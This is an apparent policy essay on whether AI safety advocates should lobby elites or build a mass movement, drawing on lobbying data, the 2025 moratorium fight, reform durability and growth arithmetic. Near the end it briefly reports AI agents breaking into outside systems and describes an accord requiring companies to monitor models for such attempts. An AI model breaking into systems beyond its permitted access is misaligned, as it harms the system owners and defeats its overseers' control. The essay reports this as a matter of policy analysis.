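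But a Republican legislator who breaks with the president takes a bigger risk than a British backbencher who signs a statement. A briefing might convince her, as it convinced da Rui and Fournes's imagined legislator, but she would also want evidence that Republicans in her state would support her. A few hundred letters from Republican voters in a state like Ohio or Utah might give her that evidence, which PauseAI's marches in London and Stop the AI Race's marches in San Francisco can't provide.

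## Industry's advantage when the public is not watching

Few Americans choose candidates based on AI policy, so legislators can usually write AI bills without worrying much about voters' reactions. The companies that would have to obey those bills follow them closely. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that organized business tends to win under these conditions, and that it loses much of its advantage once voters take an interest. If this holds for AI, advocates who rely on elite persuasion are competing with the industry where it is strongest. But public attention might produce popular laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

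### Why business wins quiet issues

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. The four countries adopted very different rules, but in each one the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often despite strong political opposition and largely regardless of which party governed.

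Culpepper's explanation starts from low salience, meaning that the average voter doesn't care about a subject such as takeover law. Politicians win few votes by mastering it, so they and the journalists who cover it defer to people who already understand it, most of whom work for the companies. Governments also hand such subjects to informal committees that include executives, which lets the executives decide what the committees discuss. Culpepper attributes managers' influence mainly to this deference and to their lobbying capacity, rather than to campaign donations.

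A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), describes one of these committees, which the Netherlands set up in 1997 to write a voluntary code for companies. A former chief executive chaired it. Pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but unions did not. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but the managers achieved their main aim, which was to keep their defenses against takeovers.

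Companies are also easier to organize than the public, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and be worth $5 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost. But each company would have good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an evening supporting it for a $5 benefit.

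These numbers are invented, and people have far more than $5 at stake if AI could kill them. But Olson's problem remains, because one more letter to a senator almost never decides the outcome, and people get the same protection whether or not they write.

Once many voters care about an issue, politicians can win votes on it and journalists have a reason to learn the details. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes a 2013 Swiss vote in which 67.9 percent of voters approved an initiative against excessive executive pay that business opposed. But companies sometimes win public fights too. The paper also describes how German banks campaigned publicly against EU rules on how much capital a bank must hold, arguing that the rules would leave small firms short of credit. The banks won over other businesses and the unions, and the EU loosened the rules. AI companies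 could try a similar campaign, warning about jobs or China.

### The industry's lobbyists in Washington

AI companies have lobbying capacity. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

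Anthropic and OpenAI hardly lobbied a few years ago. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, overtaking the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic spends as much on lobbying in about two weeks as PauseAI US planned to spend in all of 2025.

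These totals overstate how much companies spend opposing safety rules. Large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft also lobby on matters such as taxes and antitrust. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company may also lobby for a rule that its competitors oppose. Morgan and Ibsen suggest that quiet politics mainly serves leading industries that are united, which AI companies often are not.

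An episode from May 2026 suggests that private access can defeat a public campaign. Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many people in Washington had considered certain. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes his reversal to a few very rich men. That same week, more than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including the podcaster Steve Bannon, had published a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Polls also showed that most Republicans were worried about AI's effect on jobs, but this publicity alone did not offset the billionaires' access.

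AI bills that companies demonstrably weakened in private are harder to find, partly because private negotiations leave few records. The closest case is from the 2025 fight over state AI laws, when a senator accepted a compromise that may not have protected what she wanted it to.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In 2025 Congress came close to stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium put it into Trump's huge budget bill so quietly that opposition grew only after the House had passed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, voted for the bill and then said she had not known the moratorium was in it (Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). The measure was the top priority of big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

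Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, accidentally drew more attention to it. Senate rules restrict budget bills to budgetary matters, so he tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts that opponents then warned states they could lose access to all $42 billion of broadband money, not just the $500 million set aside for AI, if they regulated AI. Opponents came to include 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

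On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic. Under the deal, the moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would advance her own bill on children's online safety.

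That night the legal research group LawAI published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* notes that companies could still sue over state rules they said "overly" burdened them. There is no evidence that anyone weakened the exemptions on purpose, but a senator who cared a great deal about those laws had agreed to wording that might have let companies defeat them.

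On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Davis had already gone on Bannon's show to ask viewers to phone their senators. He said he had texted Trump urging him to stay neutral, although Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks were pressing the president the other way (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. At about 4:30 on Tuesday morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

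The fight was much closer than the vote. Mowshowitz quotes Neil Chilson, who follows technology policy, as saying that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite their side. Four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. With the 47 senators on the Democratic side, they would have had 51 votes to remove it. Losing Blackburn would have left 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. The outcome of a national campaign may therefore have depended on changing one senator's mind.

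How much credit AI safety groups deserve is disputed. Leicht thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine, and that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Transformer gives considerable credit to Encode, LawAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (a policy group that campaigns for AI safeguards), because Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. Both could be right, since Leicht's judgment covers only PauseAI, and the other three groups relied much more on analysis and coalition-building than on marches.

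Catastrophic risk had little to do with the result. Mowshowitz, who worries about it a lot, found that almost nobody mentioned it. Opponents talked about children, copyright, privacy and the power of technology companies. Greene came fairly close to mentioning it when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. Transformer guessed that the Senate would have passed a moratorium that covered only laws on extreme risks, such as California's failed Senate Bill 1047. Blackburn's deal supports this guess, because she was willing to suspend other state AI laws if the ones protecting children and artists survived.

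The episode mostly fits Culpepper's theory, since the moratorium did well while few people knew about it and failed when more did. But the average voter had probably still not heard of it by July, and opposition from governors, state legislators and the audience of one podcast was enough to defeat it. Some technology companies also opposed the moratorium, so the industry's weakness may have come partly from its own divisions.

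### Attempts at preemption since the vote

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, soon tried again. In November 2025, technology lobbyists and the Trump administration sought to add the moratorium to a defense spending bill, according to an opinion piece in UnHerd (2025). Trump also threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and to cut off their federal funding.

By June 2026 some supporters of blocking state AI laws were offering safety rules in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan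 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its national standards would include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Senators were discussing something stronger in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on private talks between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Their bill would override state AI laws but require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators had published no text, but at least one lobbyist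 was involved. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, the kind of technical question that Culpepper would expect companies to win in private.

By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The offer to safety advocates had still improved a lot since 2025, when Cruz wanted a ten-year moratorium without any federal safety rules to replace the state ones. His defeat probably meant that supporters of preemption had to offer more, because it showed that opponents could block a bill that gave them nothing. AI had also become more capable, and the incidents with AI agents over the summer may help explain why the Senate's terms were stronger than the House's.

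### Whether attention produces good policy

Blocking a law takes much less agreement than writing one. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht points out that Nashville artists and people who fear extinction could both oppose the moratorium for their own reasons. They don't agree on what Congress should do instead, and Leicht already sees the coalition dividing over it.

Leicht expects public attention to make AI policy worse, for two reasons. First, AI's effects spread through the whole economy, so voters can't easily tell what it has caused. If unemployment rises, many will blame AI whether or not it is responsible. Second, opposition to AI gets tied to existing causes, such as Bernie Sanders's campaign against corporate power. Support for an AI law then depends much more on the state of the economy and the popularity of those causes than on how dangerous AI is.

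Voters also can't see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so a politician can get as much credit for a useless measure as for an effective one. Strict limits on releasing new models, for example, would be easy to notice, but Leicht worries that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

Leicht's main example is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Leicht calls it an ineffective version of a bad idea, thinks it has almost no chance of passing, and says that even sympathizers now defend it only as a way to send a message. This is an opponent's description. A bill that can't pass may still help more moderate bills, and PauseAI US hopes its own demands will do the same.

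Congress's record before the midterms gives Leicht some support. AI was getting a lot of attention, yet the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Voters see their electricity bills every month. But attention may not have held back stronger laws, since Congress had not passed strong rules on catastrophic risk when AI got less attention either.

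The Senate draft also complicates Leicht's contrast between precise private drafting and crude public demands. Senators negotiated it in private, but the power it would create to block releases could encourage companies to keep dangerous models in-house. However, the draft's duty to prevent catastrophic risks might cover internal use, depending on the wording.

Leicht would rather keep frontier safety out of election campaigns while experts, companies and legislators work out a compromise. Leicht argues that safety advocates are not like small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because they now have money, policy ideas and allies in Washington. But the plan depends on companies being willing to compromise. Keeping AI out of campaigns also looks difficult, because less than two months after the moratorium failed, according to Woolf, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's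 Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two political groups that would target politicians skeptical of AI.

Leicht accepts that advocates have reason to turn to the public if companies refuse every compromise, and suggests using the threat of doing so to get companies to negotiate. But companies would have to believe the threat, so someone may have to build at least part of the movement that Leicht advises against.

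Leicht also describes seeking public attention as a gamble that makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and admits that it may appeal to people who think catastrophe is probable. The gamble makes most sense for someone who thinks modest rules barely reduce the risk, because even a small chance of a strong law could then be better than a guaranteed weak one. It makes less sense for someone who expects audits and incident reports to help a lot, because it risks losing them.

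### Whether experts do better on quiet or noisy issues

Research on quiet politics consists largely of case studies of companies and unions, so it offers only indirect evidence about expert groups. Culpepper (2021) notes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that powerful Danish unions also benefit from private deals, so business isn't the only group that can do well without public attention. But employers need workers to accept a deal, and an AI safety group has no workforce that could reject one. It can offer knowledge, but the companies usually know more about their own models.

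Noisy politics also hurts experts. Culpepper argues that populist politicians weaken deference to expertise, and quotes the British politician Michael Gove's remark during the Brexit campaign that people had "had enough of experts". Companies that rely on their technical authority lose influence as a result, but governments still want their investment. Safety researchers who lose their authority have far fewer other sources of influence.

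LawAI's analysis of the Blackburn deal is the best evidence that experts can do well in a fight that draws public attention. It was a technical document about a bill's wording, and its most important readers were a few senators and their staff. Blackburn might have ignored it in a week with less public attention. But Bannon and Davis were calling her office, so she had a strong reason to take it seriously, and the analysis gave her a respectable reason to change her mind. It could have this effect only because LawAI produced it within hours of the deal.

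## Whether policies won without public backing last

Supporters of mass mobilization often argue that an AI policy won by persuading officials may not survive the next election. If the official who believed in the danger leaves office and her successor doesn't share the belief, they say, he can repeal the policy without losing support, since no voters will miss it and the companies that had to obey it will be grateful.

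This argument favors building a movement only if the policies a movement wins still have defenders after the vote. The movement might stop organizing once it has won, or face a larger opposing movement.

### What makes a reform last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked why some highly praised American reforms last while others quietly erode. He studied reforms meant to benefit the general public, in fields such as taxes, farm subsidies and air travel. He accepts the first half of the argument above. He and Zelizer wrote in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that officeholders may change their minds about a policy, and that even if they don't, people with different preferences will eventually replace them.

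Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes the situation later officials face. It can do so by creating groups with a stake in the new policy, leading firms or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and breaking up the institutions its opponents relied on.

When Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that had protected existing airlines from competition. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts how the airlines that had benefited most from regulation then went bankrupt, new ones appeared, and companies invested in route systems suited to the new rules. Anyone who later wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and fight the new airlines.

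By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was undone without any change of party in the White House. It closed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists could return and ask for new loopholes. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

Airline deregulation counts against the argument that policies won by persuading elites don't last. Economists and a few politicians made the case for it, and hardly any passengers demonstrated for it, yet it has lasted for almost half a century. The companies that came to depend on it protected it.

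AI safety rules look fragile by the same standard. Patashnik told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that a policy is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall heavily on a few groups. He added that it is hard to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a lot of good. A prevented catastrophe is even harder to notice than a small drop in disease. He also gives little weight to polls taken when a law passes and much more to organized groups, so the large majorities who want AI under human control may not protect a law that provides for it.

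Most federal programs do survive, though. Patashnik cites a study by Berry, Burden and Howell, which found that a program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing substantially. Over a decade, that is about a 10 percent chance of ending and a 34 to 40 percent chance of ending or changing substantially. These were spending programs, whose recipients notice when the money stops, so AI rules could easily survive less often.

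### The record of AI policies so far

A policy fails to last when a government adopts it and then repeals, weakens, or delays it. A vetoed bill was never adopted, and the veto shows only that its supporters lacked the power to enact it at the time, not that they would have been unable to defend it later.

| Policy | How it came about | Main defenders | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order on AI | Presidential order, 2023 | Democrats, safety groups | Repeal: Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
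| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | AI companies, researchers | Weakening: new name and mission in June 2025 |
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department rules, from 2022 | Security officials, China hawks in both parties | Weakening: Trump allowed more sales to China in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Vote of the legislature, 2024 | Safety groups, actors' union | Failure to pass: the governor vetoed it |
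| California's SB 53 | Expert report, then a statute, 2025 | Safety groups, Anthropic | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Vote of the legislature, 2025 | Sponsors, safety groups | Weakening before signature; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| UK bill on the most powerful models | Labour's election manifesto, 2024 | ControlAI, more than 100 legislators | Delay: the government has not introduced it |
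| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | EU statute, 2024 | Digital-rights groups | Delay: to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Biden's executive order is the only policy here that was repealed outright, and it lasted less than 15 months. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A change of party explains the repeal at least as well as the lack of a movement does. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, which suggests they hoped it would win them votes or donors, rather than that they dropped the order because nobody was paying attention. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* notes that Trump revoked several of Biden's directives at once. The order's legal form is an equally good explanation, since any president can cancel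 an executive order with a signature.

The AI Safety Institute went through the same change of party and survived. In October 2024 more than 60 organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it was meant to test, had asked Congress to make it permanent. Congress didn't, but the Trump administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and shifted its focus to national security and American competitiveness. This is roughly what Patashnik would expect when a policy's beneficiaries are companies. The companies defended having a government office that tests models, but had much less reason to defend the word "safety" in its name.

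Chip export controls also outlived the administration that introduced them. The Trump administration's AI plan, published in July 2025, still treated them as essential, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The controls had an established office to run them and support from people in both parties who see China as a rival. But Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and lobbied for looser rules, while the danger was spread thinly across everyone else. In December 2025, Trump said he would let the company sell one of its more advanced chips to approved Chinese customers.

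The delays in Europe are the hardest to explain by a change of officials. Ursula von der Leyen headed the European Commission both when the EU adopted the AI Act and when the Commission proposed postponing its duties for high-risk systems. Companies had pressed for more time, and the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. In Britain, Labour promised binding rules, but two Labour prime ministers have so far not introduced them. Industry pressure fits these cases better than turnover does, although the 2024 European elections did bring in a more right-wing Parliament.

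However, industry pressure is only partly a rival explanation, because a company's lobbying is more effective when nobody opposes it. A campaigner could accept that lobbyists caused the European delay and still say that an active constituency would have prevented it. She would have to give up the claim about timing, though, since a policy without defenders can weaken while the people who adopted it are still in office.

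California shows what persuasion can achieve when its aims are modest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, convened a group of experts, and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has already cited the law in a class action it helped bring against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. People who can use a law in court have a reason to defend it, but companies that face lawsuits under it have more reason to want Congress to override it, as Congress nearly did with the 2025 moratorium.

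None of the eight policies came from a mass movement, so the record can't show that movement-backed AI policies last longer. All eight are also less than five years old, and according to Patashnik, laws are most vulnerable in their first decade.

Repeal has not always been final either. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for government review of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a reversal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. The reviews are voluntary, whereas Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Officials who had rejected one version of oversight adopted a weaker one about 16 months later, without a movement forcing them to.

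### The movement that won Prohibition

Prohibition shows that a mass movement can win a policy and later lose it. The Anti-Saloon League, which organized through Protestant churches, supported any candidate who would vote against alcohol and opposed any who wouldn't, regardless of party. Politicians could see and count its voters. The League and its allies won an amendment to the US Constitution, which is about as secure as an American policy can be. The ban took effect in January 1920, and the country repealed it in December 1933.

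The ban had even ruined many of its opponents by closing legal breweries and distilleries, which should have helped it last under Patashnik's theory. But millions of people regularly noticed what they had lost, while benefits such as less drunkenness were harder to credit to the law. The ban also created new opponents. Some rich businessmen hoped that taxes on alcohol would replace taxes on income, and their argument became more persuasive when the Depression reduced federal revenue. A women's organization for repeal, founded in 1929, claimed over a million members, so the League's side could no longer say that it spoke for American women. In 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had donated heavily to the League, endorsed repeal. The Democrats won that year's election on a promise to end the ban.

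The League therefore lost some of its public support and some of its elite support, and then the governing party changed. No one can say which loss was decisive. But the first movement did not keep its policy safe, because people can also mobilize against a law. Opponents of a 1988 Medicare reform succeeded much faster. Congress had passed it by a large majority, but elderly people protested against the new premiums, many of them misinformed about how much they would owe, and Congress repealed it about a year later.

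Campaigners for women's suffrage won a constitutional amendment in 1920, the year Prohibition took effect, and many women had worked for both causes. No serious campaign to repeal suffrage followed, because repeal would have taken away a right that half the adult population was using. Both policies had a mass movement behind them, but only suffrage gave a large group something it could defend.

Some AI safety measures resemble Prohibition more than others. A rule that makes a few companies pay for audits takes away nothing that chatbot users would notice. A long halt to frontier development would deny people products they have not yet had, which they would miss less than alcohol, at least at first. But if they came to believe that the halt was holding back new medicines or higher wages, opposition could grow every year. A movement that won a stronger policy would have to do more afterward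 to keep it in place.

Even so, Prohibition lasted nearly 14 years, more than eleven times as long as Biden's executive order on AI. Someone who thinks the most dangerous period of AI development will be over within a decade might consider that long enough.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 was won without public backing, and it is not yet clear whether it will last. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they try to get into systems they shouldn't. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should receive their reports and make sure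 the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Not all the signatories described it as the White House did. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

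One precedent is the set of promises that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, recounted in Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). All the accord's signatories except xAI were among those companies. They promised internal and external testing before release, but two years later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to it. Google may not have broken its promise, since other outsiders could have done the testing. The trouble with voluntary terms is that a company can read them narrowly or stop following them without anyone voting to repeal them.

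The accord became more specific on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted. By December 31, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

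Auditors are the first group with an obvious stake in keeping the accord in place. Within six weeks of the signing, two people from the industry had published articles asking for stricter terms. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assessments, described a "giant loophole" in the deal in *Schellman CEO*. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argued that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both want business, which fits Patashnik and Zelizer's observation that when a reform with thinly spread benefits lasts, it is often because it pays somebody to provide a service, and the providers then defend it.

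Auditors would be better at keeping audits going than at keeping them strict, because the companies they audit choose and pay them, and an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the contract. Investors could also help. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If it told shareholders that an outside auditor checks its safety controls, it would have to explain to them why it was dropping the auditor before doing so.

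The accord also depends heavily on the present mood. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Patashnik and Zelizer raised a similar worry about the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. They suggested that if the stock market was booming ten years later, opponents could more easily dismiss the law as a response to a crash that was long over. A year without a serious AI incident might have the same effect on the accord, and so might a president with no personal attachment to it.

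A statute would protect the accord from some of this. The accord lapses if companies lose interest and the White House doesn't press them, but a law stays in force until Congress has the votes to change it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

In the meantime, outsiders can check whether companies meet the deadlines. On January 1, a journalist or a few dozen letter-writers could ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, which would take far less organizing than a march. They can't do the same for the voluntary model reviews that companies agreed to in August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for those reviews, so outsiders might never find out if a company stopped cooperating.

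## Whether a movement can be built in time

Some advocates accept that a movement could protect a policy from repeal but doubt that it could win one before dangerous AI arrives. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that lobbying policymakers seems quicker than persuading the whole public, and that speed matters if dangerous AI will arrive soon. This argument rests on the premises that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years, that a mass movement would need longer than that to change policy, and that persuading decision-makers would take less time. If all three are true, advocates have good reason to concentrate on decision-makers.

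### How soon powerful AI may arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who worked on the update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also moved his forecast earlier. He now thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in 2028.

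The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel it polled in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

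The forecasts differ partly because they cover different milestones, and AI might automate AI research well before it can outdo a good judge or therapist. The panel also answered before the summer's incidents with AI agents and the autumn's new models. But these differences can't fully account for a gap of two decades. A movement that takes five years to build would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right, and more than fifteen years early if the panel is right. An advocate who can't tell which group is right has some reason to fund both quick and slow work.

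The short forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but many of these campaigns are trying to bring about a slowdown. If a modest policy delayed the most powerful systems by a year, organizers would have another year to build a larger movement.

### How fast a movement would have to grow

Whether a movement takes too long depends on how large it has to be. Suppose it starts with N active supporters, needs T of them, and doubles every d months. Then

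time needed = d × log₂(T / N)

The table starts from 5,000 active supporters. That number and both doubling times are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for any real group.

| Target | Active supporters | Doublings | Time, doubling every six months | Time, doubling every two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 people in each of 50 House districts | 10,000 | 1.0 | 6 months | 2 months |
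| 200 people in each of the 435 House districts | 87,000 | 4.1 | About 2 years | About 8 months |
| 3.5 percent of Americans | About 12 million | 11.2 | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |

A movement's target size matters far more than its starting size. Starting with 10,000 supporters would reduce the number of doublings needed by only one, while aiming for 87,000 people instead of 12 million would reduce it by seven.

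Real groups have mostly grown more slowly than either assumed rate. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI across all countries. If every applicant became active and nobody left, 5,000 supporters would take 25 months to double. The next doubling would take 50 months, because a steady inflow doesn't compound. Attendance at the London marches looks more hopeful, since the highest estimate for November 2026 implies a doubling about every five months since February. But the San Francisco marches did not clearly grow. Doubling every six months therefore looks optimistic for a whole country, and doubling every two months would be much faster than the growth recorded so far.

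Da Rui and Fournes think growth can compound if organizers spend their time training other organizers. They call this method recursive organizing and trace it to Ella Baker's work in the US civil rights movement. They hope to reach critical mass in two to three years. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the money would produce a large and effective movement in less than two years. His forecast appears in a fundraising appeal, so it is probably optimistic.

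Da Rui and Fournes's own evidence also suggests a limit on speed. They cite sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were also going and some organizing experience. If the same is true of AI activism, a group can't get committed members just by convincing strangers that the danger is real, and friendships don't form fast enough to double every two months. This limit matters less for small requests. Da Rui and Fournes note that low-commitment actions can spread between people who barely know each other, and writing one of 200 letters from a district takes much less courage than volunteering in Mississippi did.

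Location is a harder problem for the target of 87,000. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk are common around San Francisco and presumably scarce in most rural districts, so a movement could reach 87,000 nationally and still have nobody to send to many representatives. A campaign that needed only 50 undecided members of Congress would have to find 10,000 people, all of them constituents of those members. The outcome of the 2025 fight over state AI laws may have depended on one senator from Tennessee.

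Nobody knows whether 200 people are enough to sway a representative with about three quarters of a million constituents. She would probably notice them if her office had never received a letter about AI, but she might still conclude that they can't unseat her.

### Why 3.5 percent may be the wrong target

The largest target in the table comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. With Maria Stephan, Chenoweth studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede. Chenoweth found that none had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took an active part at the campaign's peak. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth reported two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and warned against treating a description of past campaigns as a recipe. Most successful campaigns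 never reached 3.5 percent.

The figure may not be even a rough guide for AI policy. A dictator can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, which is more likely when their own relatives are in the crowd. A movement for an AI law instead needs legislators to vote for a bill and, usually, a president to sign it. Many of the policies that advocates want also require a foreign government to agree.

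Americans have come close to testing the figure. *Black Lives Matter May Be the Largest Movement in U.S. History* (Buchanan, Bui and Patel, 2020) used polls to estimate that 15 to 26 million people had joined the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd. That is roughly 5 to 8 percent of the population, but it includes everyone who took part over several weeks, whereas Chenoweth counted people at the peak. Some states and cities changed their policing rules. The House passed a federal bill, but the Senate did not. A movement for AI safety could therefore reach 12 million people and still fail in Congress. It could also succeed with far fewer if they were the voters a few legislators worried about.

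### What the nuclear freeze campaign won, and when

The US nuclear freeze campaign is a better comparison because it asked an elected government to stop a technological race with a rival. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

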